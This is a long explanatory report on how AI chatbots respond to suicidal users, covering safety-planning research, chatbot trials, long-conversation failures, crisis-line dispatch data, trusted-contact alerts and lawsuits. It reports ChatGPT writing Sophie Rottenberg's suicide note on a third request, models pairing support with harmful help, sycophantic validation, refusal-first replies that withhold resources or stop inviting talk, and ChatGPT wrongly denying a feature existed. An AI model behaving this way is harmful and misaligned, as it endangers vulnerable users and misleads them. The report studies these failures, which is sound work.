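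According to *Exploring Potential Obstacles and Solutions to Implementing a Safety Plan*, a safety plan typically lists warning signs, coping steps, ways to reduce access to dangerous means, and three kinds of contact: people who can distract the person, people they can ask for help, and professionals. In *Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults*, a pilot trial, the clinician talked through the person's most recent crisis and explained why a plan might help before starting the form.

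Much of the plan comes from that conversation. If Dana says things got bad after she lay awake rereading old messages, she has described a warning sign and suggested a first step, leaving her phone in another room. ChatGPT instead told Sophie Rottenberg, whose case the first section introduced, to create a safety plan, and gave her headings for triggers, coping strategies and emergency contacts, with a few generic examples. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told Michigan Public that Sophie found the advice easy to ignore, "probably because it was a lot of bullet points".

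The chatbot should not ask Dana to promise to stay alive. Doctors once asked patients for such promises, called no-suicide contracts. *Safety Planning*, a review of planning before patients leave psychiatric hospitals, finds no evidence that these contracts reduce suicidal behaviour. Patients who have made such a promise may also hide their intentions to avoid disappointing the clinician.

It is better to ask Dana whether she thinks she would use each step of her safety plan. Among young people in emergency departments, those who felt less able to use steps such as calling a crisis hotline had a higher rate of later suicide attempts, according to *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*. Their lack of confidence may not have caused the attempts, but if Dana doubts she would call a hotline, the plan needs a different step in its place.

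### What trained helpers have achieved

The best-known study of safety planning took place in emergency departments for American veterans. Barbara Stanley and her colleagues compared 1,186 patients who made a safety plan and then received telephone calls with 454 patients who received usual care. Healio (2018) reported that 3.03% of the first group and 5.29% of the second engaged in suicidal behaviour over six months (odds ratio 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.95). If the plan and the calls caused the whole difference, they would prevent suicidal behaviour in about one of every 44 patients who received them.

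They may not have caused all of it. Five departments offered the plan, and the researchers identified the four comparison departments retrospectively, as NEJM Clinician points out, so the two sets of hospitals could have differed in other ways. Some later papers, including the one on young people in emergency departments, wrongly call the study a randomised trial. That paper also gives a pooled estimate for adults, in which safety planning cut the risk of suicidal behaviour by 43% (95% confidence interval 20% to 59%).

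*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a group at very high risk. The researchers recruited 800 people in two American jails who had attempted suicide or had suicidal intent in the past month, and followed the 655 who were released. Everyone received extra monitoring and emergency referrals. Just over half also made a safety plan with a clinician, who then tried to phone them several times over six months.

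In the year after release, people with a safety plan had 42% fewer suicide events than the other group, averaging 1.82 compared with 3.11. This measure combined attempts, preparatory acts, suicide-related hospital stays and deaths. People with a plan also made 55% fewer suicide attempts.

In the raw counts, similar shares of people had no suicide event, 45.3% with a plan and 46.6% without. But only 3.5% of those with a plan had ten or more events, compared with 8.6% of the others. The plan did not significantly reduce the severity or duration of suicidal ideation, or delay the first event. So it seems to have helped mostly by making repeated crises less frequent. Only three people in the trial were confirmed to have died by suicide, too few to show whether planning prevents deaths. Gregory Brown, who developed the method with Stanley, also worked on the trial, though the staff who assessed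 the outcomes did not know who had received a plan.

Longer treatments with good trial evidence, such as the collaborative therapy CAMS and dialectical behaviour therapy, require more from both the therapist and the patient. A chatbot can use a question from CAMS or a coping exercise from dialectical behaviour therapy, but the trials tested whole courses of treatment, so they don't show that a single question or exercise works on its own.

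Caring contacts are much simpler. After a crisis, a clinician or service sends letters, postcards or emails that remind the person of coping steps and reasons for living. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* found that 10 of 16 programmes included follow-up contact by telephone or in writing, with between one and eleven contacts.

Keeping in touch does not always work. The review *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* describes a randomised trial of the Contact+Connect programme that found no significant effect on suicide attempts. None of the five randomised trials in the review found a significant reduction in men's suicidal ideation. Safety planning appears to work better with follow-up calls or coordinated care than alone, according to the narrative review *Suicide prevention in primary health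 care among socially vulnerable populations*.

### How far the results carry over to software

In both of the large safety-planning studies, someone telephoned the patient afterwards. A general-purpose chatbot usually waits for the user to return, so a developer who adds only a safety plan has copied only the easier part of the treatment. A company could send a message the next day to users who agree to it. It is unclear whether a message from software would help as much as a call from a clinician who remembers the person.

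Software can learn much of the form of a clinical interview. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), 32 psychiatrists role-played patients, and 15 others scored the transcripts without knowing which version of a model had conducted each interview. The version trained on simulated patients did better than the untrained version in 77% of 60 matched pairs. In separate simulations, however, the trained version left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of interviews, and it underestimated acute danger in 12.9% of cases designed to be difficult. A chatbot that makes such errors this often would need close supervision.

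There is some direct evidence for chatbots built for therapy, mostly from people with depression or anxiety. The most prominent trial, by Heinz and colleagues in 2025, tested Therabot, a generative chatbot that more than 70 specialists helped refine, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*. The participants, 210 according to *The Digital Mirror*, had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, those who used Therabot had improved more than those on a waiting list, and the difference in eating-disorder symptoms remained at eight weeks. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls the results encouraging and recommends larger trials with more demanding comparisons.

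A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because the people on it know that they are getting nothing. Staff also monitored the Therabot conversations for safety, so the trial tested the chatbot together with its human monitors. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot of another product, in which automated alerts went off for 8% of participants. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, though none led them to contact anyone. A small team can do this for a pilot, but not for a service with more than a billion weekly users.

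Other trials leave the same gap. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies and found short-term falls in depressive symptoms but mixed results for anxiety. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to general-purpose products because its trial of 185 adults included ChatGPT as one of three groups, but they set out to measure depression, anxiety and wellbeing. A chatbot could improve all three in mildly depressed volunteers and still handle a suicidal user badly.

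Users often report that chatbots help them. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) cites a RAND study in which 92.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK. Of those who had used chatbots for their mental health, 66% found them beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis.

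In the same survey, 11% of these users said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These reports, positive or negative, can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Surveys also miss anyone who has died by suicide, and users might rate a chatbot as very helpful simply because it agreed with them.

### Replies that don't invite an answer

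To have a supportive exchange, a chatbot needs to leave the user room to continue. In *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026) considered this one of five minimum safety behaviours for answering a high-risk disclosure. They tested six models with single messages about suicide, violence, abuse, psychosis or neglect, and scored 30 replies from each model. A score of 1 means every reply showed the behaviour.

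| Safety behaviour | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Names the danger explicitly | Claude, 1.00 | Grok, ChatGPT and Llama, below 0.50 |
| Expresses empathy or concern | ChatGPT, 1.00 | Llama, 0.33 |
| Encourages the user to seek help | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 1.00 | Llama and Grok, below 0.83 |
| Gives a specific resource | DeepSeek, 0.83 | Grok, 0 |
| Invites the user to continue | Claude and Grok, 0.83 | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama, 0 |

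ChatGPT and Grok failed in different ways when replying to one clear statement of suicidal intent. ChatGPT expressed sympathy, said it couldn't offer the support the user needed, and urged them to talk to someone else, but gave no number. Grok asked what had been weighing on the user most, but also gave no number. Claude gave several numbers and asked whether the user wanted to say more.

Santos and colleagues argue that safeguards that default to refusal prevent some harmful replies but can also suppress useful content, such as a list of resources. In their view, asking the user an open-ended question shows continuing support, reveals other risk factors and gives a person time to step in. Their test was small, and companies have since replaced the models they tested. The test also covered several kinds of emergency, so the scores don't measure responses to suicidal users alone.

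In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) used the same five behaviours to study longer conversations. Forty-three American clinicians, three of them trainees, played five invented clients. At each of seven turns, the client disclosed one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The clinicians put each disclosure into their own words and marked which behaviours the reply contained. They annotated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in April 2025.

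The model invited further talk in only 14% of its replies, and it was just 16% as likely to do so at the seventh turn as at the first. Nearly every reply expressed empathy and told the user to reach out to someone, but only 41% gave a specific resource. The replies named the danger more often as the disclosures accumulated. Because invitations to talk became rarer, a user who kept disclosing could have less and less reason to answer, even while receiving sympathy each time.

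Judd and colleagues worry that this pattern will feel like rejection to people who chose a chatbot because they feared being judged. That is plausible, but the clinicians compared the replies with clinical guidelines and did not observe suicidal users. The researchers tested one 2025 model, and other models may behave differently. Each turn also added a risk factor and lengthened the conversation, so the study can't show whether the model withdrew because of the added risk factors or the conversation's length.

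Researchers disagree about whether an invitation to continue is a good sign. Peart and colleagues mention another multi-turn study in which 14% of replies encouraged the user to keep interacting, and they appear to regard this as a shortcoming. Judd and colleagues consider the same percentage too low. The conflict may come partly from counting different kinds of invitation together. "What has today been like?" invites Dana to talk about the danger, while "Shall we plan your week next?" keeps her using the product but changes the subject. A developer should judge those two invitations separately.

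### What goes wrong in long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer. More recent research helps explain which abilities weaken and when.

In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without, at various points in therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. They asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify the statements that showed suicidal ideation, and scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a rater misses real cases or raises false alarms.

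The clinicians' average F1 was 0.86 both at the start of a conversation and after 200 turns. Every family of models got worse as the conversation lengthened, but eight of the nine proprietary models still did better than the clinicians after 200 turns.

The models' performance also depended on the content of the earlier conversation, and it fell most when that content was adversarial. Repeating the instructions typically recovered 89% of the lost performance in therapy conversations, but only 38% with one kind of adversarial context. Developers can therefore limit some of the damage with little effort by having the system restate its safety instructions as a chat goes on.

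In that experiment, the models were told what to look for. Detecting danger while helping with something else, as a chatbot must in ordinary use, appears to be much harder. Peart and colleagues wrote nine scenarios around the same everyday conversation, in which a user asks for help with things like cooking and a message to a friend. Each scenario contained five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. No single sign was meant to amount to a crisis, but together they were a reason for concern. The researchers either put all five in one message at the 21st turn or spread them through the conversation, then compared the replies at the 21st turn with standards set by three community mental health support workers.

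| Models | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

Both versions of the conversation were the same length, so length alone can't explain the gap. Most of the models failed to put scattered signs together. The scenarios did not centre on stated suicidal intent, and three support workers are too few to represent their profession. But the gap is very large for four of the six models, all of them from recent generations, and a person heading towards a crisis may well mention sleep, food and missed classes on different evenings.

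A model can also recognise distress and then agree with the conclusions the user draws from it. This tendency to validate whatever the user says is called sycophancy. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, those who talked with a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

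When a chatbot agrees too readily, most users get bad advice about something like a quarrel, but a suicidal person may be asking it to agree that nothing will change or that their family would be better off without them. The chatbot can listen, the third step above, without agreeing. It can accept that Dana is in pain without accepting that her sister would recover quickly from her death.

Dependence on a chatbot is harder to measure. In a four-week randomised study of 981 people, those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less. Participants largely decided how much to use it, so lonelier people may have used it more. The study gives developers a reason to watch for dependence, but it doesn't show how much of the loneliness the chatbot caused.

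The ease of confiding in a chatbot makes it useful but may also encourage secrecy. In another experiment that Peart and colleagues describe, people talked to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and showed sadness more openly, than those who thought a person was controlling it. Someone who can't yet tell a friend may be able to tell a machine, but may then feel less need to tell the friend.

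### Sophie Rottenberg's conversations

Rottenberg's log contains most of these problems. Much of it was ordinary, according to Michigan Public, such as when she asked ChatGPT for recipes, help with cover letters and names for her new puppy. She also asked "Harry", the therapist persona she had set up, about psychiatric drugs, doses and interactions. Her parents, who were close by, had found her doctors, and her father, a psychologist who studies depression, had found her a therapist. In the mornings they could see she had been on her phone, but it didn't occur to them that she was spending hours with a chatbot.

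Rottenberg wanted to build better habits, and ChatGPT readily produced routines for her. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read the log, thought it was answering Rottenberg's requests without responding to her state of mind. ChatGPT also praised Rottenberg's courage. Her mother, Reiley, believes a good therapist would instead have assessed the danger and challenged Rottenberg's harsh judgement of herself by asking what she had done to deserve it.

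Whiteside also saw shame in the log that ChatGPT neither recognised nor questioned. When Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist about the suicidal thoughts, Whiteside thought it "really warranted an exploration of why". Whiteside would have wanted the chatbot to tell Rottenberg that many people have been in the same situation and found someone they could trust, and then to help her work out what to say to her therapist or parents. That would have taken more conversation about suicide, but its purpose would have been to help her confide in someone.

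Rottenberg asked ChatGPT to write her suicide note. It refused twice, but the third time it wrote the note she left for her parents. Reiley said the note didn't sound like her daughter.

Advocates of referral can point out that months of conversation helped her keep a secret. In response, advocates of engagement can say that ChatGPT hardly engaged with her, since it gave her lists and never pursued the reason for her silence. Both readings of the log are fair, but neither excuses the note.

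OpenAI told NPR that it has since strengthened its safeguards with advice from mental health experts. Many newer models do better in simulations, but writing tasks are still a weak point.

### Help and harm in the same reply

In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, published an evaluation that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which more than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate. Seven of these behaviours are well understood clinically, while the rest, such as help with creative writing about suicide, are more exploratory.

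The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide in these conversations, and they connected users with human support more often than older ones. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, some recent models still helped with farewell notes to loved ones, or wrote stories about suicide when the details suggested the user was writing about themselves.

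According to Axios' *Study*, a news report on the evaluation, models increasingly gave support and harmful help in the same reply. A model might encourage the user to seek support and then write the farewell note anyway. Older models more often wrote it without expressing concern, so this is some progress. But the newer reply would pass a simple check for empathy and a hotline number.

Transluce also found that, apart from resource banners, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the API. Cantor and colleagues found a large difference between the two, but they counted direct answers to single questions, while Transluce scored whole conversations. An app's protections may work well on a direct question but do little when a story turns darker over twenty messages.

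OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised data on how people talk to their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic, but many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases. The results are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often real users receive harmful help.

The engagement view's answer to all this is to refuse the dangerous task and keep talking to the person. Suppose that, after an hour, Dana asks for help with a goodbye letter to her sister. The chatbot might write:

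> I won't help write a goodbye letter, but I want to keep talking with you. Has something changed in the last hour? Are you closer to acting on this? If there are things you want your sister to know, we could find a way to tell her now, while she can answer. You could start with "I haven't been fine, and I didn't know how to say it." Would you send her that tonight?

In this reply, the chatbot treats the request as new information about the danger, so it asks about timing again. It also acknowledges that Dana has things to say to her sister. The chatbot has to keep refusing if the user repeats the request. ChatGPT gave the right answer twice in Rottenberg's case, so a developer should test what happens when a user asks a third time, or reframes the request as a short story the next day.

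Fiction needs more care, because many people write about suicide without being suicidal. If a character begins to share the user's job, family and recent troubles, the chatbot can ask whether any of the story is about the user. This only briefly interrupts someone who is just writing fiction. If the user says yes, the chatbot should put the story aside and talk with them about their own situation. It should withhold anything dangerous even if the user says no, because people do not always tell the truth about this.

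Advocates of referral can reasonably reply that the models in these simulations often failed to both refuse a task and support the person, and that each further message gives them another chance to fail. Poor recognition is also a problem for a hard stop, because a chatbot that hasn't recognised a short story as a disclosure will finish the story instead of ending the conversation. The decline over many turns, and the risk that a chatbot takes the place of other people, are arguments against long conversations in particular.

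A firm refusal doesn't solve the second of these problems. Dana could write to a chatbot every night for four months, receive an excellent reply each time, and still tell nobody else. If she comes back with the same crisis, the chatbot should ask who else knows about it and, if nobody does, what stopped her from telling someone. It should become more insistent about involving one particular person and spend less of the conversation on general comfort. It also needs some memory of the earlier conversations to recognize that the crisis is recurring.

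To learn whether a conversation of this kind went well, developers could check in a week later with users who agree to it and ask whether they have told another person about their suicidal thoughts. Developers can't judge the conversation by its length or the user's rating, because a dependent user may write for hours and be very satisfied.

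## Alerting other people to the danger

If Dana comes back every night and still tells no one else, the developer has to decide whether to alert someone. The options below run roughly from least to most intrusive, though some users would rather have a stranger read their messages than have a parent learn about them.

| Option | Who decides | On what evidence | What consent the user gave |
|---|---|---|---|
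| Urge the user to tell someone | The user | Their own knowledge of how they feel | Full, at the time |
| Alert a trusted contact | Company reviewers, after an automated flag | The conversation | Given in advance, though the user may no longer want the alert |
| Alert a parent | The company | A conversation on the teenager's account | A link between the accounts, which the teenager may have had little choice about |
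| Have company staff read the conversation | The company | An automated flag | At most, acceptance of the company's terms |
| Send emergency services | A crisis counsellor or company employee, and then police and doctors | The conversation, and later an examination in person | None required |

Only the first option leaves the decision with the user during the crisis. Every other option starts with a classifier, which may raise several false alarms for each real disclosure, so the more intrusive options need much stronger evidence than the classifier's flag.

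### Trusted contacts

OpenAI began rolling out its Trusted Contact feature in May 2026. Suppose Dana had turned it on in the spring. In her settings, she could name one adult, such as her sister. Her sister would receive an invitation explaining the role and have a week to accept it. If she declined, Dana could ask someone else.

When Dana later writes that she won't be here after the weekend, four things should happen:

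1. An automated system detects that she may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her sister, and suggests ways to start that conversation herself.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, her sister gets a short message by email, text or in the app.

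Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety* includes a template of the message sent to a trusted contact. The message names the user, states that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to expert guidance. It contains no details or transcript of the chat.

This protects Dana's privacy, but her sister can't tell from the message whether Dana had a passing thought or plans to act tonight, so she might reasonably wait until morning to call. With only one contact, the alert also achieves little if that person is asleep.

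The warning in the second step gives Dana a chance to speak to her sister first. Dana can also remove her contact at any time, presumably including after the warning and before the reviewers finish. A developer could block removal during a crisis, but the alert would then no longer depend on her consent.

Few people may know that the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reports that ChatGPT had never mentioned it to the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee, her editor or several other users. Nor did it tell a colleague who set up a new account. When Chatterjee asked about the feature in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app, and did not confirm that the feature existed until she insisted. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode and that adoption was "good", but gave no figures.

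ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is already in distress, which is a bad time to set it up. The contact has up to a week to accept. Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple when she tried them but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. People in focus groups she ran with colleagues wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubts that a chatbot can persuade people to sign up if they have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because they often believe they are a burden. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would ideally offer the feature to every user before any emergency, which OpenAI could do on the sign-up screen.

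### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents before it introduced Trusted Contact. It sends a parent an alert when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress. Adults can choose their trusted contact, but a teenager's alert goes to whichever parent linked the accounts.

When the user is a child, a parent is often the right person to tell, because parents are usually there at night, can put dangerous things out of reach, and can take the child to a doctor. The most obvious failure is that the alert never arrives, as happened in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

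Some teenagers are suicidal because of what happens at home. If a girl tells a chatbot that her father hits her and that she wants to die, an alert to him could put her in more danger and teach her not to confide in anyone again. If a teenager's parents don't know he is gay, an alert may lead them to ask questions that force him to come out, even if it contains no transcript.

Reviewers could catch some of these cases if they read enough of the conversation to learn whom the teenager fears. They would also need someone else to alert, such as a child protection service or a second adult whom the teenager named when the accounts were linked. Otherwise they must choose between alerting a dangerous parent and alerting nobody. It is unclear how often parental alerts backfire, but companies could help find out by following up after alerts and publishing the results.

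### Company staff and the police

In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company planned an exception only for users under 18. If one had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz still knew of no company that escalated self-harm cases to law enforcement. OpenAI's May announcement of Trusted Contact describes ChatGPT encouraging users to contact emergency services, but not staff doing so for them. Companies may have changed their practice since.

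Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether an AI should breach confidentiality when someone is in imminent danger, as clinicians must. But a clinician has usually met the patient and can ask more questions before deciding, while a company reviewer has only the text.

### How often crisis lines send help without consent

Crisis lines have far more experience with this decision. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline (2024) requires its counsellors to try the least invasive option first. If a person at imminent risk still can't or won't act to stay safe, or an attempt is under way, the counsellor must request emergency services with or without consent. A supervisor must be available at all hours to give advice and must review every such request, ideally within 72 hours. The network dropped the term "active rescue" when it revised this policy in 2022, but a former crisis line director told Mad in America, a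 website critical of psychiatry, that little had changed in practice.

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) compiles four years of reports from the network's centres. Drapeau works for Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs 988.

| | Local centres | National backup centres |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 |
| Emergency services sent | 38,759 (2.0%) | 19,457 (1.7%) |
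| With the caller's consent | 16,779 | 10,125 |
| Without consent | 16,402 | 7,281 |
| Sent, but could not find the person | 5,578 | 2,051 |

Counsellors sent help without consent on about 1 call in 130, but that average includes many callers who were in no immediate danger. When counsellors at the local centres judged that a caller was at imminent risk, they sent help without consent about a quarter of the time. Dana has said when she expects to die, so a chatbot would mislead her if it quoted the 2% figure as her own chance of a police visit.

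The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline states publicly, in *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters*, that over half of emergency dispatches have the caller's consent. In Drapeau's figures the share is 46%, and it exceeds half only if the people responders couldn't find are left out. Responders from local centres failed to find the person about one time in seven. A chatbot company would probably do worse because it seldom knows a user's address.

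Dispatch rates also varied widely between centres. In 2007, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. The centres reported voluntarily and didn't all record dispatches in the same way, which may explain some of the variation.

In *The Problem With 988*, Leigh, Latty and colleagues (2024) argue that the 988 network understates how often it uses emergency services. They cite a survey of 21 states in which crisis lines sent police on an average of 3.6% of calls, and on 17.3% in the highest state. But the survey included centres outside 988 and averaged the states' rates without weighting them by number of calls, so it doesn't show that the network's own figure is wrong. Their complaint about secrecy is stronger, because they asked the federal agency that oversees 988 for data on these interventions, and two years later it sent a partial reply that included no such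 data.

Some services won't send anyone against a caller's wishes. Leigh and colleagues describe grassroots hotlines that work this way, and The Listening Place in Britain comes close. An American hotline that takes this position can't join 988 or receive its funding, because every centre in the network must agree to intervene without consent when its policy requires it.

### After a psychiatric hospital stay

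Active rescue can lead to a stay in a psychiatric hospital, and people are at very high risk of suicide just after they leave one. *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge*, a Swedish study (2026), cites pooled rates of about 2,950 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first week, 2,060 in the first month and 494 over one to five years. Because these are annual rates, the first means that about 57 of every 100,000 patients die by suicide in the week after discharge.

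Hospitals admit people who are already severely ill, often in the worst weeks of their lives, so we can't conclude from the rates that hospitals cause these deaths. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a 2026 review, attributes at least part of the excess risk to this selection of patients. Selection can also explain some of the fall in risk over time, because a crisis that led to an admission may continue for a few weeks and then pass. To separate the effect of the hospital from the effect of the illness, researchers need to compare admitted patients with similar patients who went home instead.

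Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, found such a comparison in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They studied 16,630 adults under 65 at their first assessment by an emergency doctor for involuntary hospitalisation. Patients usually saw whichever doctor was free next. Doctors near the top of the range hospitalised 93% of their patients, and those near the bottom hospitalised 64%. If the two groups of patients are otherwise alike, a difference in their later outcomes probably comes from the extra hospital stays.

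For every 1,000 patients, the strict doctors hospitalise 290 more than the lenient ones do. If about three more of the strict doctors' patients die within three months, the extra stays raised the risk of death by 3 ÷ 290, or about one percentage point.

Hospitalisation raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to about 2.1%. It also raised the risk of a violent crime charge from 3.3% to about 5.9%. Hospitalised patients earned less in the following months, and more of them used a homeless shelter for the first time, so lost work and housing may explain part of the harm.

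These estimates apply only to patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would send home, about 43% of the sample. Emanuel and colleagues warn in their *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* on the study against concluding that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good. The county hospitalised 78% of the people it assessed, so its borderline patients may have been less ill than those elsewhere. The measure of death includes accidental overdoses, so the effect on suicide alone is unknown.

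deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, objects that strict and lenient doctors' patients may have differed in how ill they were, and that the outcomes were too rare for the sample. The first objection is weaker than it sounds. The patients' recorded characteristics helped predict whether they were hospitalised, but not how strict their doctor was. Differences that nobody recorded could still matter. The second objection is fair, and a study in another county would help.

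The larger problem for a chatbot company is that the study's main result doesn't measure the effect of sending people to hospital, because every patient had already been taken there, usually by police. Emanuel and colleagues also compared officials who were more or less willing to approve a relative's request for an assessment, and found no significant effect of the assessment on deaths. However, the estimate was too imprecise to show that the assessment was harmless.

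### When the crisis is brief

The best argument for rescue is that many suicidal crises pass quickly. Emanuel and colleagues themselves cite research finding that most people who attempt suicide thought about it only briefly beforehand, so keeping someone safe for a short time could save their life. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline (2024) adds that people typically remain ambivalent about dying until the end, and that calling a suicide prevention service is probably a sign of that ambivalence.

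The case for alerting others is most persuasive when an attempt is already under way, because waiting for consent from someone who is losing consciousness is hard to defend. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listening to American crisis calls heard 33 such attempts. Counsellors sent emergency services in six, eight callers changed their minds, and in ten the counsellor started no rescue. In response, the crisis line network wrote its first rules on imminent risk. By 2012, counsellors at eight centres were sending help in about 77% of attempts in progress, and in 30% of them the caller agreed. Nobody can say how many of these callers would otherwise have died.

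The argument from ambivalence is weaker for chatbots. A person who calls 988 has chosen a suicide prevention service, while Dana opened a general-purpose program and asked it not to involve a hotline. She may well be ambivalent, but opening ChatGPT is little evidence that she wants to be rescued.

The findings from Allegheny County are a reason for caution in borderline cases, which would be common for a company working from typed messages. The company should send emergency services, if at all, only when an attempt is in progress or the user is about to act, and only after a trained person has read the conversation. Bringing in a crisis line first would be better, because a counsellor can talk to the user and already works with local responders.

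### Whether alerts keep people silent

In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that the 988 crisis line would send law enforcement, and 40% worried about being forced to go to hospital. The poll did not measure how many people had stayed silent because of these worries.

Leigh and colleagues collected 210 survey responses and 26 interviews from people who had been through mental health crises. Some said they had avoided hotlines altogether. Others called but chose their words carefully, and one described the standard safety questions as a "gate that you have to pass" to get help. Trans Lifeline, a hotline that campaigns against intervention without consent, helped pay for the research, and such a small sample can't show how common these experiences are. But the accounts do show that callers who think an honest answer may bring the police have a reason to hide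 how much danger they are in.

None of this evidence comes from chatbots. The effect could be larger with chatbots, since people seem to disclose more readily when they believe no human is involved. It is probably smallest when the alert goes to a trusted contact, because the user chose that person and can remove them.

Alerting other people can do more harm than good if it deters too many suicidal users from disclosing, because those users lose the benefit of the conversation as well as the alert. Suppose that an alert adds a quarter as much benefit as the conversation itself. The policy is then harmful overall if it deters more than one in five of the users who would otherwise disclose. If an alert adds as much benefit as the conversation, the limit is half. Alerts can also do harm, so the real limits are lower.

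OpenAI could measure whether the prospect of an alert discourages people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. It could invite a random half of its users to set up a trusted contact and explain plainly when it would alert that person. If fewer people in that half than in the other later mention suicidal thoughts, the explanation may be discouraging disclosure.

It shouldn't hide the alerts to avoid that result, because a user who later learns that a disclosure triggered an alert may never confide in a chatbot again. When Dana asks who will find out, the model should be able to check whether she has a trusted contact and answer her truthfully.

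## Lawsuits, statutes and the pressure they put on design

If Dana died by suicide, her sister could sue the chatbot's developer, and a court might examine the conversation line by line. Developers know this when they decide whether the chatbot should stop such a conversation or continue it. Families have filed dozens of suits against chatbot makers, mostly in the United States, but judges have decided few of the legal questions so far.

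### The claims and the defences

| Claim | What the family must show | A typical allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product's design was unreasonably dangerous and caused harm | The model validated whatever the user said |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger and gave no adequate warning | Nobody told parents what long chats could do |
| Negligence | The company owed the user reasonable care, fell short of it, and so caused harm | The company released the model without enough testing |
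| Wrongful death | One of these wrongs caused the death | Relatives claim for their own loss |

Many of the suits also rely on strict product liability, under which a family must show that the product was defective but not that the company was careless. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Strict liability generally does not apply to services, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service.

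Companies can also argue that the suicide had other causes, or that the user broke the terms of use. They can claim that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. They can invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies.

A company may also deny that it had any duty to act. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, sued over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That defence is harder to use when a classifier has already flagged a user as suicidal. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) describes a California law that removes another defence by barring developers from escaping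 liability on the grounds that the AI acted autonomously.

### Raine v. OpenAI

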